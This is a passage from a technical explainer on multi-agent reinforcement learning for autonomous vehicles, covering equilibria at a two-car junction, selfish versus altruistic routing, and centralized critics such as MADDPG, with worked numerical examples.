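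A weaker goal is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents follow a joint random plan and none of them would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, a coin toss could choose which car goes. Each car would then earn 2 on average, whereas a car that ignored the coin would earn −3.5 by always going or 0.5 by always yielding. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that, under a standard type of assumption about computational hardness, no polynomial-time algorithm can find such equilibria to high accuracy in every game, so fast independent learning cannot achieve even this weaker goal in general. The paper also gives what appears to be the first independent algorithm that is guaranteed to approach such an equilibrium in any game of this kind, in time that grows more slowly than an exponential.

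These results concern the worst case, and some games have enough structure to avoid it. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) names two classes with known guarantees. One is two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Driving is not zero-sum, because both cars lose in a crash. The other class, Markov potential games, is more promising for driving. In these games, when any one agent changes its policy, a single score called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own expected reward.

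The two-car junction has a potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a car's own reward when only that car switches its action. The potential is 0 if both yield, 3 if exactly one goes and −8 if both go. For example, if A is going and B switches from yielding to going, B's reward falls from 1 to −10 and the potential falls from 3 to −8, a drop of 11 in each. Both learners are therefore increasing the same function, even though neither one's reward includes the other's. The equilibrium at 3/14 is a saddle point of that function, which is why small differences grow there.

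For games of this class, *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses an update that moves each player only part of the way toward a better policy. With a suitable step size, this converges to an approximate equilibrium. The partial updates serve the same purpose as the small steps in the example, where full jumps led to endless crashing and waiting. Real traffic may not have a potential, however, because cars differ in their goals and one car's choice now affects which situations the others face later. The guarantee also covers only players whose movements do not depend on what the others do, and a car at a junction can be physically stopped by another.

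### Modeling the other drivers

Instead of hoping that the other policies stay still, a learner can try to keep track of them. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms by how they deal with other agents that may change. Adapted to cars, their five categories are:

| Approach | What the learner does | What it assumes about other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Learns as if the surroundings were stable | Their policies stay fixed |
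| Forget | Favors recent experience over old | Recent driving is a good guide to what comes next |
| Target | Prepares for a particular type of driver | They belong to that type |
| Learn a model | Predicts their actions from past behavior | They keep a policy long enough for the learner to identify it |
| Theory of mind | Models how they model the learner | They reason about it in a known way |

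Every row still contains an assumption, and the more elaborate methods are not necessarily safer. WoLF-PHC, an algorithm in the "forget" group, changes its learning rate to cope with a partner that is also learning. Its designers intended it to converge when both agents use it, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that it loses its convergence guarantee if the other agent uses a different algorithm. A carmaker cannot control which algorithm a competitor uses.

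A vehicle can model another by counting its actions. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player records how often the other has taken each action and plays the best response to those frequencies. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues place it in the "ignore" group because it treats the other player's strategy as fixed. At the junction, two cars that start with identical records can keep choosing the same action at the same time. Both yield until the recorded frequency of going drops below 3/14. Then both go, crash, and return to yielding. In the long run, each car correctly estimates that the other goes three times in fourteen. They still lose about 2.1 points each per crossing, because they always go at the same time and the recorded frequencies don't capture timing.

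Deeper reasoning can fail in a similar way. Suppose each car first guesses that the other goes half the time. Its best response is to yield. A car that takes a second step and expects the other to yield will go. The cars coordinate only if they reason to different depths. If both stop at the first step, they both wait, and if both take the second, they collide.

Liang and colleagues tested a learned model of the other cars on connected cars that have to change lanes around a slow vehicle. They split driving into a low-level policy that handles steering and speed and a high-level policy that chooses whether to keep lane, slow down, accelerate or change lane. The cars first learned the low-level skills alone, so other learners could not disrupt that stage. They then trained together on the high-level choices, and each car also trained a network to predict which maneuvers the others would choose.

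The policy takes these predictions as an input, so a car can choose its maneuver based on what its neighbors are likely to do. The critic also uses the latest predictions when it estimates the value of the next situation, which partly corrects for the stored experience being out of date. Maneuvers are easier to predict than every small movement of the wheel because each maneuver lasts for several time steps.

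The lane-changing car's predictions for one neighbor settled quickly, but those for another took about 12,000 of the 14,000 training episodes, so for most of the training it relied on an unfinished model of that neighbor. The method also assumes that every car can observe the maneuvers the others have chosen so far. Connected cars could broadcast their maneuvers, but human drivers do not, so the learner would first have to guess a human driver's maneuver from the car's motion. A car that is slowing down, for example, may be about to turn, stop or let someone in.

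### Learning without the Markov assumption

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) wanted a method that works even when no simple state description captures how other road users behave. Methods that learn scores for actions, like Q-learning, need the Markov property, and so do methods that learn to predict the next state. They observed that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, don't need it.

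Let $\theta$ be the weights of the policy network and $R$ the total reward of a whole drive. The standard formula for the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The algorithm makes the actions the car took during a drive more likely in proportion to how well the drive went. The probability of a drive is the product of the probabilities of the car's own actions and the probabilities of everything the rest of the world did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the rest of the world do not contain $\theta$, so they disappear from the derivative, however complicated they are and however far back the other drivers' memories go.

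The formula gives the right answer at the two-car junction. If B goes with probability $q$, the sum in the formula is $1/q$ when B goes and $-1/(1-q)$ when B yields. Multiplying these values by the rewards and averaging gives $(3 - 13p) - p = 3 - 14p$, the slope used earlier. B's learner does not need $p$ as an input.

However, the formula assumes that the surrounding traffic follows one fixed pattern of behavior. Other drivers can react to the car in any way during a drive, but if they learn new reactions between drives, the average combines drives from before and after the change. Even a perfect estimate shows only how to improve in the current traffic. The two learners at the junction followed exactly these slopes, and chance still decided which one yielded.

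The method is also noisy, and safety makes the noise much worse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a reward between −1 and 1 for ordinary drives and a large penalty for a crash. The penalty has to be much larger than a billion to keep the crash rate to one in a billion drives. With a smaller penalty, the learner may accept more crashes in return for quicker overtaking. The variance of the reward is then more than a billion, and at that crash rate the learner would need about a billion drives, on average, to encounter a single crash.

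They therefore took safety out of the learned policy. The policy chooses only what they call desires: a target speed, a position in the lane and, for each nearby car, whether to give way, take the way or keep a distance. A conventional planner then looks for the path that best meets those desires without breaking hard safety rules. To reduce the noise further, they arranged decisions in a hierarchy, so some choices could be judged over two or three seconds instead of the full 25 seconds of a merge.

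The planner reintroduces an assumption about other drivers, because it needs a predicted path for each nearby car over the next second to keep a safe distance. The safety rules are absolute, but they apply to predicted positions, so they can fail if a car swerves unexpectedly.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the system on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many have to cross to the other side before the road divides. The policy first learned to imitate human drivers. The researchers then split the simulated cars into two sets and froze one while the other learned. When learning converged, they swapped the roles, repeating this for 10 rounds. Freezing makes the fixed-policy assumption true during each round, and taking turns also settled the two-car junction quickly. But this method requires someone who can make half the cars stop learning. The researchers call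 the work a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data, and they leave comparisons with other methods to later work.

### The case for learning alone

Despite these problems, training cars separately is attractive, mainly because a company can do it without anyone's permission. It can train its car against whatever traffic it can simulate or record, without access to the other cars' policies or rewards. It is unlikely to get access to a competitor's policy anyway. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, remark that private developers are unwilling to reveal how their test vehicles drive and interact with other road users.

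Independent learning can also accommodate human drivers. According to Di and Shi, researchers who apply reinforcement learning to automated vehicles usually treat human drivers as part of the environment. A central learner has to do the same, so in mixed traffic it makes the same assumption about human drivers that an independent learner makes about every other vehicle.

The assumption that other vehicles' behavior stays fixed is probably more accurate for human drivers than for other learning cars. A person's driving habits change over months or years, while a policy in training can change thousands of times in a day. Human drivers differ from one another, but a learner that encounters enough of them faces a fairly stable mixture, though they may gradually learn to push in front of cars that always yield. The assumption also roughly holds for automated cars that learn only before release,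 because their policies stay the same until the next software update.

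## Does learning alone make a vehicle selfish?

The independent learners so far have each maximized their own reward, while the central learner maximized the total. These pairings are common, but neither is necessary. Who updates a policy is one design choice, and whose reward the updates aim to raise is another. Palanisamy also keeps the two apart, sorting driving tasks into independent, cooperative and competitive ones separately from the choice between central and decentralized learners. All four combinations are possible:

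| | Each car's own reward | The total reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learners** | Each car learns the quickest route for itself | Each car learns its own route, but its reward also counts the delay it causes others |
| **Central learner** | One server trains all the cars but scores each on its own trip | One server trains eight cars to clear a junction as quickly as possible as a group |

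Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tried close versions of all four in a small simulation. Every day, 22 drivers chose between a short road with a yield sign and a slightly longer road with priority. All 22 began as simulated human drivers and settled on the short road. Ten of them then switched to automated cars, which learned the choice from scratch. The reward was based on either a car's own travel time or its own time plus a heavily weighted score for the delay it caused everyone else.

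With the own-time reward, the automated cars averaged 64.1 seconds under independent Q-learning and 62.0 seconds under MAPPO, a method that trains with information from all the cars. Adding the delay score cut these times to 59.2 and 57.7 seconds. The human drivers' times fell much further, from 70.3 to 51.7 seconds under independent Q-learning and from 64.4 to 51.1 seconds under MAPPO. Changing the reward therefore had a larger effect than changing the learner. However, the short road was the best choice both for each driver and for the group, so even a selfish goal favored it. The selfish cars failed to find it in the training time available, and the delay score gave them a clearer signal.

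### Two cars that share one reward

At the two-car junction, suppose A and B still learn separately, but each now receives the sum of both rewards. If A goes with probability $p$, B's reward for going is −20 when A also goes and 4 when A yields, an average of $4 - 24p$. B's reward for yielding is 4 when A goes and 0 otherwise, an average of $4p$. The two averages are equal at $p = 1/7$, or about 0.14.

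When each car received only its own reward, the balance was at 3/14, or about 0.21, so sharing the total makes each car give way sooner. If both cars go with probability 1/7, each earns 2/7, or about 0.29, up from 0.21. Collisions fall from nearly 5 percent of crossings to 2 percent. But both cars now wait in 73 percent of crossings, and their joint total of 0.57 is still far below the 4 they could earn.

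The shared reward removes a conflict of interest, since both learners now value the two good outcomes equally, but they still have to settle on the same one. If both switch to their best responses at the same time, they can still collide. With the same small steps as before, the gap between $p$ and $q$ grows by 28 percent per step instead of 14, so one car soon always goes, though which one still depends on chance. Tan's hunters had the same trouble when a catch required two of them.

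A car that learns from the total reward also needs to know how well the other cars are doing. In *Z-Merge* (2025), a design for highway on-ramps, a roadside unit sends each vehicle the average speed, density and queue lengths in nearby zones, and the vehicle's reward combines its own efficiency with that of the surrounding traffic.

### When the best route for each is not the best for all

Vehicles that each learn from their own reward could still reach the highest total reward at the junction. But in route choice, selfish decisions can leave drivers as a group permanently worse off than they could be, even when every driver has learned perfectly.

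Suppose 1,000 cars travel from a suburb to a city each morning. A wide road always takes 20 minutes. A short road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The short road is quicker as long as it has fewer than 1,000 cars, so everyone takes it and needs 20 minutes. This is a Wardrop equilibrium, in which all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is quicker. The system optimum, the split with the lowest total travel time, puts 500 cars on each road. Half the drivers then need 15 minutes and half need 20, for an average of 17.5.

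Drivers miss the optimum because each one ignores the delay to the others. If $f$ cars use a road and each takes $t(f)$ minutes, one more car raises the total travel time by

$$\frac{d}{df}\bigl[f\,t(f)\bigr] = t(f) + f\,t'(f)$$

The first term is the car's own travel time, and the second is the delay it causes everyone else. With 1,000 cars on the short road, these are 20 and 10 minutes. A driver who counted both would add them up to 30 minutes and take the wide road.

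Now let 400 of the cars be automated, while the 600 human drivers keep choosing whichever road is quicker for them. The outcome depends on what the automated cars try to minimize:

| Automated cars minimize | Cars on the short road | Automated cars' average | Human drivers' average | Everyone's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each its own time | 1,000 | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| The fleet's total time | 800 | 19 min | 18 min | 18.4 min |
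| Everyone's total time | 600 | 20 min | 16 min | 17.6 min |

In the last row, the automated cars all take the wide road. They gain nothing compared with selfish driving, but each human driver saves four minutes. A fleet owner would prefer the middle row, where a central controller serves only its own customers, so central control can be selfish too. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) describes such a controller by the weights it puts on human drivers' time and on the fleet's. Weights of 0 and 1 give a selfish fleet, 1 and 0 an altruistic one, and −1 and 0 a malicious one that tries to slow human drivers down.

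The last row does not require a central controller. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) prove that when each automated car chooses its route to lower everyone's total travel time, the equilibrium is the same as when a central planner with that goal routes the cars. The proof requires convex travel times, meaning that each added car slows a road at least as much as the one before. It treats traffic as a continuous flow and only compares equilibria, so it doesn't show that cars learning separately would reach that equilibrium.

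Altruistic routing doesn't always help either. If 1,500 cars made the trip and all the drivers were selfish, 1,000 would take the short road and 500 the wide one. Sending 400 altruistic cars down the wide road would change nothing, because human drivers would switch to the short road until it had 1,000 cars again. Yi and Wei give conditions under which altruistic cars improve the total, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the network.

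The loss from selfishness also varies with the kind of driving. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) measure it by the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. This ratio is 20/17.5, or about 1.14, in the example with 1,000 cars. They studied cars that interact at close range and whose costs depend on comfort, progress and distance from other cars. When they trained each car separately on its own cost, the resulting equilibria were close to efficient in every scenario they considered. Their mathematical guarantees are looser and apply only to cars that commit to a whole path in advance. The difference from routing makes sense, since a near miss is bad for both cars, while the delay a commuter adds to a road falls mostly on other people.

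### Automated commuters in Ingolstadt

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulations of the road networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins, France, with 523. Simulated human drivers first spent 300 days learning to choose among four routes each. The researchers then replaced some of the drivers with automated cars that each learned independently, and trained the cars for 10,000 simulated days before a 100-day test.

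Each car's reward was $-e_i - \beta m_i$, where $e_i$ is its own travel time, $m_i$ is the delay it caused all other vehicles, and $\beta$ sets how much that delay counts. A car with $\beta = 0$ is selfish. The researchers computed $m_i$ by rerunning the day without that car and comparing everyone else's travel times.

The table shows results for Ingolstadt with 40 percent automated cars. Each number is the travel time saved compared with the days before automated cars arrived, so a negative number means longer trips. The last three rows use $\beta = 0.1$.

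| Cars whose reward counts delay to others | Human drivers | Automated cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66% | +3.74% | +0.50% |
| All automated cars | −1.06% | +3.79% | +0.88% |
| The 40% with the most influence on traffic | −1.25% | +3.78% | +0.76% |
| The 10% with the most influence on traffic | −1.50% | +3.78% | +0.61% |

Selfish automated cars gained partly at the expense of human drivers. When the cars took into account the delay they caused, the human drivers' loss shrank by about a third, but those drivers were still worse off than before. Psarou and colleagues report that the automated cars also benefited, but the gain is only 0.05 percentage points, so it is safer to conclude that the cars lost nothing on average.

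Raising the weight to $\beta = 0.2$ cut the overall saving to about 0.4 percent, less than with selfish cars. Human drivers gained another 0.1 points, but the automated cars lost 1.3. This is surprising, because a weight of 1 should make a car's reward track the total exactly. A likely reason is noise in the delay score, which adds up small changes in about a thousand trips. Many of these changes have little to do with the car's choice of route, so a larger weight can obscure the clear signal from the car's own travel time.

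The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs one extra simulation per automated car per day, or about 4.1 million in all for Ingolstadt. Each car learns independently, but its reward depends on a simulator that can rerun the whole city without that car. The simulated human drivers kept their old route habits throughout. Real drivers would respond to the new traffic, which could shrink their losses or shift those losses elsewhere.

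### Mixing a car's own reward with its neighbors'

For cars that interact at close range, several researchers borrow an idea from social psychology called social value orientation. It describes how much a person cares about others by an angle $\phi$. A car's reward becomes

$$r_i \cos\phi + r_i^{\text{others}} \sin\phi$$

At 0° only the car's own reward counts, and at 90° only the others' does.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, used this formula with the average reward of the cars within a set distance. Their method, CoPO, also learns the angle. It first improves the driving policy for the current mix of rewards, then shifts the angle in the direction that would raise the average reward of all cars. They trained each version eight times in five simulated scenes and measured the percentage of cars that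 reached their destinations:

| Scene (cars at the start) | Own reward | Neighborhood average | Learned mix | Average of all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout (40) | 70.8 | 65.7 | 73.7 | 0 |
| Intersection (30) | 60.5 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 0 |
| Tollgate (40) | 82.9 | 57.3 | 86.1 | 0 |
| Bottleneck (20) | 72.4 | 71.6 | 79.7 | 0 |
| Parking lot (10) | 61.1 | 6.3 | 65.0 | 0 |

The mix did best in every scene, with the largest gain at the intersection, where cars that maximized their own reward rushed into the middle and blocked one another. When each car learned directly from the average reward of all cars (last column), no car arrived. Peng and colleagues explain that a car could not connect its own behavior to an average over so many others. This is the credit assignment problem again, and it is more severe than with a central learner because each learner sees only its own part of what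 happened. CoPO avoids it by using the global average only to tune the angle, while the policies learn from nearby rewards. The cars shared one set of network weights, so they were not fully independent learners.

*COIN* describes a milder form of the same failure, "lazy agents" that receive a high group reward because other cars drive well. It adds the average reward of all cars to each car's own reward and uses a centralized critic to estimate how much each car contributed to that average.

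Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, studied a highway merge with four automated cars and 20 simulated human drivers. One angle set how much weight an automated car gave to others, and a second divided that weight between automated cars and human drivers. When all the automated cars gave weight to both groups, a human driver failed to merge in 12.2 percent of test runs. When only one car did, the failure rate was 74.4 percent. The best value of the first angle lay between pure selfishness and pure altruism.

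These failure rates probably overstate how much altruism would help in ordinary traffic. Toghi and colleagues designed the scene so that no automated car could open a gap without help from the others, and a bonus for a successful merge dominated the reward.

### Who loses when the total goes up?

A group's total reward can rise while one person's trip gets worse. Suppose a car is waiting to leave a side street. Letting it out would save it 30 seconds but slow 20 cars on the main road by 2 seconds each, or 40 seconds in all. Making it wait therefore keeps the total delay lower, and the same is true for every new group of 20 cars. Peng and colleagues warn that cars trained on summed rewards may sacrifice themselves to improve the group's score.

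The Ingolstadt results contain a possible case of cars sacrificing their own time for others. When only the most influential 10 percent of automated cars counted the delay they caused, their own trips became 0.18 percent longer than before automation, while the other automated cars saved 4.21 percent. The influential cars were unusual to begin with, so their trips may explain part of the gap. When a random 10 percent counted delay instead, they still saved 3.45 percent. But commuters make the same trip every day, so any sacrifice would fall on the same people each time.

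The losses can also be small. In the 2025 experiments by Psarou and colleagues, ten automated cars drove on the roads of the French town of Saint-Arnoult. Taking everyone's delay into account shortened six of their trips, one by 7 seconds, and lengthened the other four by less than 2 seconds each.

One remedy is to weigh long delays more heavily, for example by penalizing the square of each delay. Holding up 20 cars for 2 seconds then adds 80 points to the penalty, while making one car wait 30 seconds adds 900, so the car gets out. Another remedy is a constraint, such as a maximum wait that no gain for the group can override. Wen and colleagues' method for limiting collision risk could in principle limit waiting times too. Mixing each car's own reward into the shared one also helps, because the car then gives some extra weight to its own passenger.

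Leaving human drivers out of the total is a separate problem. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024) finds that even a modest share of automated cars that minimize their collective travel time can put the remaining human drivers at a disadvantage. In Toghi and colleagues' merge, automated cars trained to benefit only one another failed to help the human driver in most runs. Including human drivers in the total prevented most of those failures. Helping one merging car also did not slow traffic overall, since both human-driven and automated cars traveled farther on average than they did among selfish automated cars.

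To include human drivers, however, the designers have to guess what those drivers want. Toghi and colleagues used measures such as a driver's speed, and gave nearby drivers more weight than distant ones. A driver who would rather keep a long gap than go faster would get the wrong score.

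## What changes if only the training is centralized?

In a simulator, one program holds every car's observations and actions. Centralized training with decentralized execution uses this information during training but not when the trained cars drive. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as a design principle rather than a single algorithm. In the most common version, a centralized critic guides the training of a separate actor for each car.

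### One update at a highway merge

Nakka and colleagues used this design to train connected cars that join a single-lane highway from a single-lane ramp. Inside a 90-meter control zone, the cars shared data through a coordinator that made no driving decisions. Each car's actor received six numbers: the position and speed of its own car, the car ahead on the same road, and the car ahead on the other road. It used these to set an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² ten times per second.

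Each car also had its own critic, which estimated that car's future reward. The critic received every car's six numbers and acceleration, or $7N$ inputs for $N$ cars. Three cars trained together, so each critic had 21 inputs.

The algorithm trains the networks on random samples from a memory of all three cars' driving. For car 1, an update works as follows:

1. Take a stored moment and run all three actors on the observations from one step later, to find what each car would do next.
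2. Score that next situation with car 1's critic, discount the score and add the reward car 1 received. The result is the target $y_1$.
3. Adjust the critic so that its score for the stored moment moves closer to $y_1$.
4. Vary car 1's acceleration slightly while keeping the other cars' accelerations fixed, and check which way the critic's score rises. Adjust car 1's actor in that direction.

The target is

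$$y_1 = r_1 + \gamma\, Q_1\bigl(s_1', s_2', s_3', \mu_1(s_1'), \mu_2(s_2'), \mu_3(s_3')\bigr)$$

where $s_i'$ is what car $i$ observes one step later and $\mu_i$ is its actor, which outputs one definite acceleration rather than probabilities. To keep the target steady, the first two steps use slow copies of the networks, which move only 1 percent of the way toward the current ones at each update.

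After training, the critics and all the copies are no longer needed, and each car keeps only its six-input actor. Four of the six inputs describe other cars, so each car still needs data from them. Nakka and colleagues acknowledge that their cars rely on accurate information from one another and are not robust to errors in it.

Training ran for 15,000 episodes of up to 50 seconds. A car earned more for driving close to the 15 m/s limit and lost points for coming within half a meter of another car. Each car got a bonus if they all merged without a collision. The researchers then tested eight cars at once by copying one of the three trained actors' weights to all of them. This was easy because an actor has six inputs however many cars are present, whereas a critic for eight cars would have needed 56.

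The eight cars merged without collisions, and in five further runs with random starting speeds no car had to stop. But the safety distance was only half a meter, which a car at 13 m/s covers in about 0.04 seconds. There were also no human drivers. Nakka and colleagues did not train a version with decentralized critics, so the results don't show how much the centralized critic contributed.

### Where the method came from

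The merging cars learned with MADDPG, which *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced for agents that may cooperate, compete or do both. Separate learners face a moving target and noise that grows with the number of agents, and MADDPG was designed to fix both problems. In the paper's example of the noise, agents each choose at random between two actions and earn a reward only if they all choose the same one. Each added agent halves the probability that a single trial points the learners in a helpful direction.

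The method uses an actor and a critic because plain Q-learning has no separate actor. A car trained by Q-learning picks its actions by comparing scores, so it couldn't use scores that depended on the other cars' current actions, which it doesn't know on the road.

MADDPG trains one critic per agent, so each agent can have its own reward, which suits cars with their own destinations. COMA, a similar method from the same period, trains one critic for a team with a shared reward. To assign credit to a car, COMA compares the score of the team's actions with the average score across the actions that car could have taken instead, keeping the other cars' actions fixed. A car that brakes needlessly therefore scores badly even when the team does well.

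Of the three kinds of access described earlier, MADDPG requires the ability to run the other cars' policies, because the critic's target is computed from their next actions. It does not require permission to change those policies. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) assumes this access in the cooperative case, which is reasonable for one company's simulator. Lowe and colleagues also describe an alternative in which each agent learns approximate copies of the others' policies from their observations and actions. A carmaker could do this with a competitor's cars only if it knew what those cars had observed.

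### Why the critic's problem is steadier

At the two-car junction, suppose A's chance of going rises from 0.2 to 0.3 as it learns. A centralized critic for B has a separate score for each pair of actions, and none of these scores changes. A decentralized critic has one score for each of B's own actions, which has to average over what A does:

| What the critic scores | A goes 20% of the time | A goes 30% of the time |
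|---|---|---|
| **Centralized:** both go | −10 | −10 |
| **Centralized:** B goes, A yields | 3 | 3 |
| **Centralized:** B yields, A goes | 1 | 1 |
| **Centralized:** both yield | 0 | 0 |
| **Decentralized:** B goes | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| **Decentralized:** B yields | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The decentralized critic keeps rating going above yielding until its estimates adjust, even though yielding is now the better choice. The centralized critic's estimates don't need to change. Lowe and colleagues explain that once the state and everyone's actions are known, the probabilities of what happens next don't depend on the policies that produced those actions. Old records therefore stay useful. If both cars go, B loses 10 points, however often A goes now.

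The scores are completely stable only if the game ends after one step. Suppose the cars get a second try whenever both yield, and B always goes on the second try. Ignoring the discount, the centralized score for "both yield" is then the value of that second try, which falls from 0.4 to −0.9 when A's policy changes. In a merge lasting many seconds, nearly every score depends on future driving in this way. In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) accordingly describe both kinds of critic as non-stationary, but expect the centralized one to cope better because its targets vary less.

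### The same direction on average, with more noise

A critic with more information might be expected to produce better-coordinated cars. Lyu and colleagues proved that on average it pushes the actors in exactly the same direction as decentralized critics do. Their proof assumes that:

- the agents share one reward;
- the critics have fully learned the correct values for the current policies;
- both kinds of critic work from histories of observations and actions, with the centralized critic receiving everyone's.

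The reason is that a correct decentralized score is the average of the centralized scores over whatever the other agents might have observed and done:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Q(h, a) \mid h_i, a_i\,\bigr]$$

Here $h_i$ and $a_i$ are one agent's history and action, and $h$ and $a$ are those of all agents. The same averaging works when B has its own reward, as at the junction. If B goes and A goes with probability 0.2, the centralized critic returns −10 one time in five and 3 the rest of the time. The mean is 0.4, which a correct decentralized critic returns every time.

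The centralized critic's estimates have a variance of about 27, while the decentralized critic's have none. One time in five, the centralized critic's estimate pushes B strongly away from going, even though going is better than yielding on average, by only 0.2. B would have to go about 680 times before the typical error in its average score fell to 0.2. Lyu and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, a centralized critic never reduces the variance of the policy updates and usually increases it. Some of the extra variance comes from the other agents' actions, as here, and some from differences in what they have observed.

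A decentralized critic averages over the other cars while it learns its scores, so it needs many crossings to arrive at a score of 0.4. With a centralized critic, the averaging happens in the actor's updates instead.

The equal averages also mean that a centralized critic does not solve coordination problems by itself. Lyu and colleagues show this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and share the reward:

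| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result, 11, requires both agents to choose their first action. But if agent 2 starts by choosing at random, agent 1's first action earns −6.3 on average and its third earns 3.7. Both agents therefore shift toward their third action, which earns 5 when they both choose it. A centralized critic quickly learns that the first pair is worth 11, but each actor's update still averages over what the other agent currently does, so the actors never learn to choose that pair. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, centralized and decentralized critics both led to the poorer result, while a central controller always found the best one.

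In practice, critics are never fully accurate because policies keep changing, which leaves the critics' scores somewhat out of date. This error tends to be larger for decentralized critics because their scores are harder to learn. The choice is therefore between noisier updates with a centralized critic and more outdated ones with a decentralized critic. Lyu and colleagues don't expect either to be better in every case.

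### Critics that receive the true state

A simulator can also give the critic the true state, including things no car can observe. A critic that receives only the state usually has a much shorter input than one that receives a history, but Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that it can push policies in the wrong direction on average.

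Suppose a cyclist is hidden behind a van. In half of the drives, the car detected the cyclist riding behind the van and will slow down in time, for a reward of 1. In the other half, it did not and will hit the cyclist, for a reward of −10. The true state is the same in both cases, so a state-only critic scores both at the average, −4.5, when the correct scores are 1 and −10. The critic's scores therefore don't credit the car for having detected the cyclist, or encourage it to learn to slow down and look.

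Lyu and colleagues use a standard test problem called Dec-Tiger, in which two agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger. The agents can listen for it, but they hear correctly only 85 percent of the time. In one example, both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice and are about to open the right-hand door. The researchers put the value of listening again at 19.93, but a state-only critic scores it at −18.175, whichever door the tiger is behind.

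The bias is small when a car can drive well from its current observation alone. Lyu and colleagues found this to be true of many popular benchmarks, which may explain why researchers rarely noticed the bias. The same is probably true of the merging cars, since they received exact data about the cars that mattered most. It is less likely to be true on a city street where parked vans block the car's view.

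Giving the critic both the state and all the histories removes the bias. Lyu and colleagues recommend this as the default when the nature of a task is unclear:

| What the critic receives | Average update, if the critic is accurate | Noise in the updates, if the critic is accurate | Difficulty of learning the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car's history | Correct | Lowest | Usually hardest |
| All cars' histories | Correct | Same or higher | Easier, but inputs grow with the number of cars |
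| The true state only | Can be wrong | At least as high as with all histories, when the average is correct | Often easy |
| All histories and the state | Correct | Highest | Often easy |

### Newer ways to reduce the noise

Work from the past 14 months shows that the extra noise depends on how the critic is used. *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning agents that share a task with teammates they don't control. The setting resembles a fleet of connected cars among human drivers, except that the agents and their teammates all share one reward. The paper examines whether the critic should also receive the teammates' histories.

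In their method, the critic supplies a baseline, which the algorithm subtracts from an estimate of the return. Suppose A goes exactly when its camera shows a clear road, which happens 20 percent of the time, and B goes half the time. B cannot see A's camera image, but the critic can receive it in a simulator. The critic's baseline for B is −4.5 when A will go and 1.5 when A will yield. If B goes, its reward is still −10 or 3, but subtracting the baseline leaves −5.5 or 1.5, which reduces the variance from 27 to about 8.

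If B yields, the same baseline raises the variance from 0.16 to about 8, because the reward is 1 or 0 and subtracting the baseline leaves 5.5 or −1.5. Averaged over B's two actions, the variance still falls from 13.6 to about 8. McAlinden and colleagues show that, in general, the baseline reduces the variance for a given action if its value and the action's value rise and fall together strongly enough as the teammates' histories vary. In their experiments, critics given the teammates' histories did at least as well as critics given less information.

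Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reduce noise in a different way. Their centralized critic scores every action the other player might take next, and the algorithm averages the scores, weighted by the other player's actual probabilities. At the junction, it would compute $0.2 \times (-10) + 0.8 \times 3 = 0.4$ directly instead of returning −10 or 3. This requires A's policy as well as its action. Fan and Farina worked on zero-sum games such as poker, so it is not yet known how much the method would help drivers.

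A critic can also leave out irrelevant agents. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a critic limited to the relevant agents gives less noisy updates than a fully centralized one when both are unbiased. This should help in traffic, since a car on the far side of town adds noise but almost no information about a merge.

### Splitting one total score

The other main family of methods, value factorization, keeps Q-learning but handles missing information differently. Each car learns to score its actions from its own observations, and training fits these scores so that together they predict the group's total reward. On the road, each car picks the action it scores highest.

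In VDN, the simplest version, the total is the sum of the cars' scores:

$$Q_{\text{total}} = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + \dots + Q_n(h_n, a_n)$$

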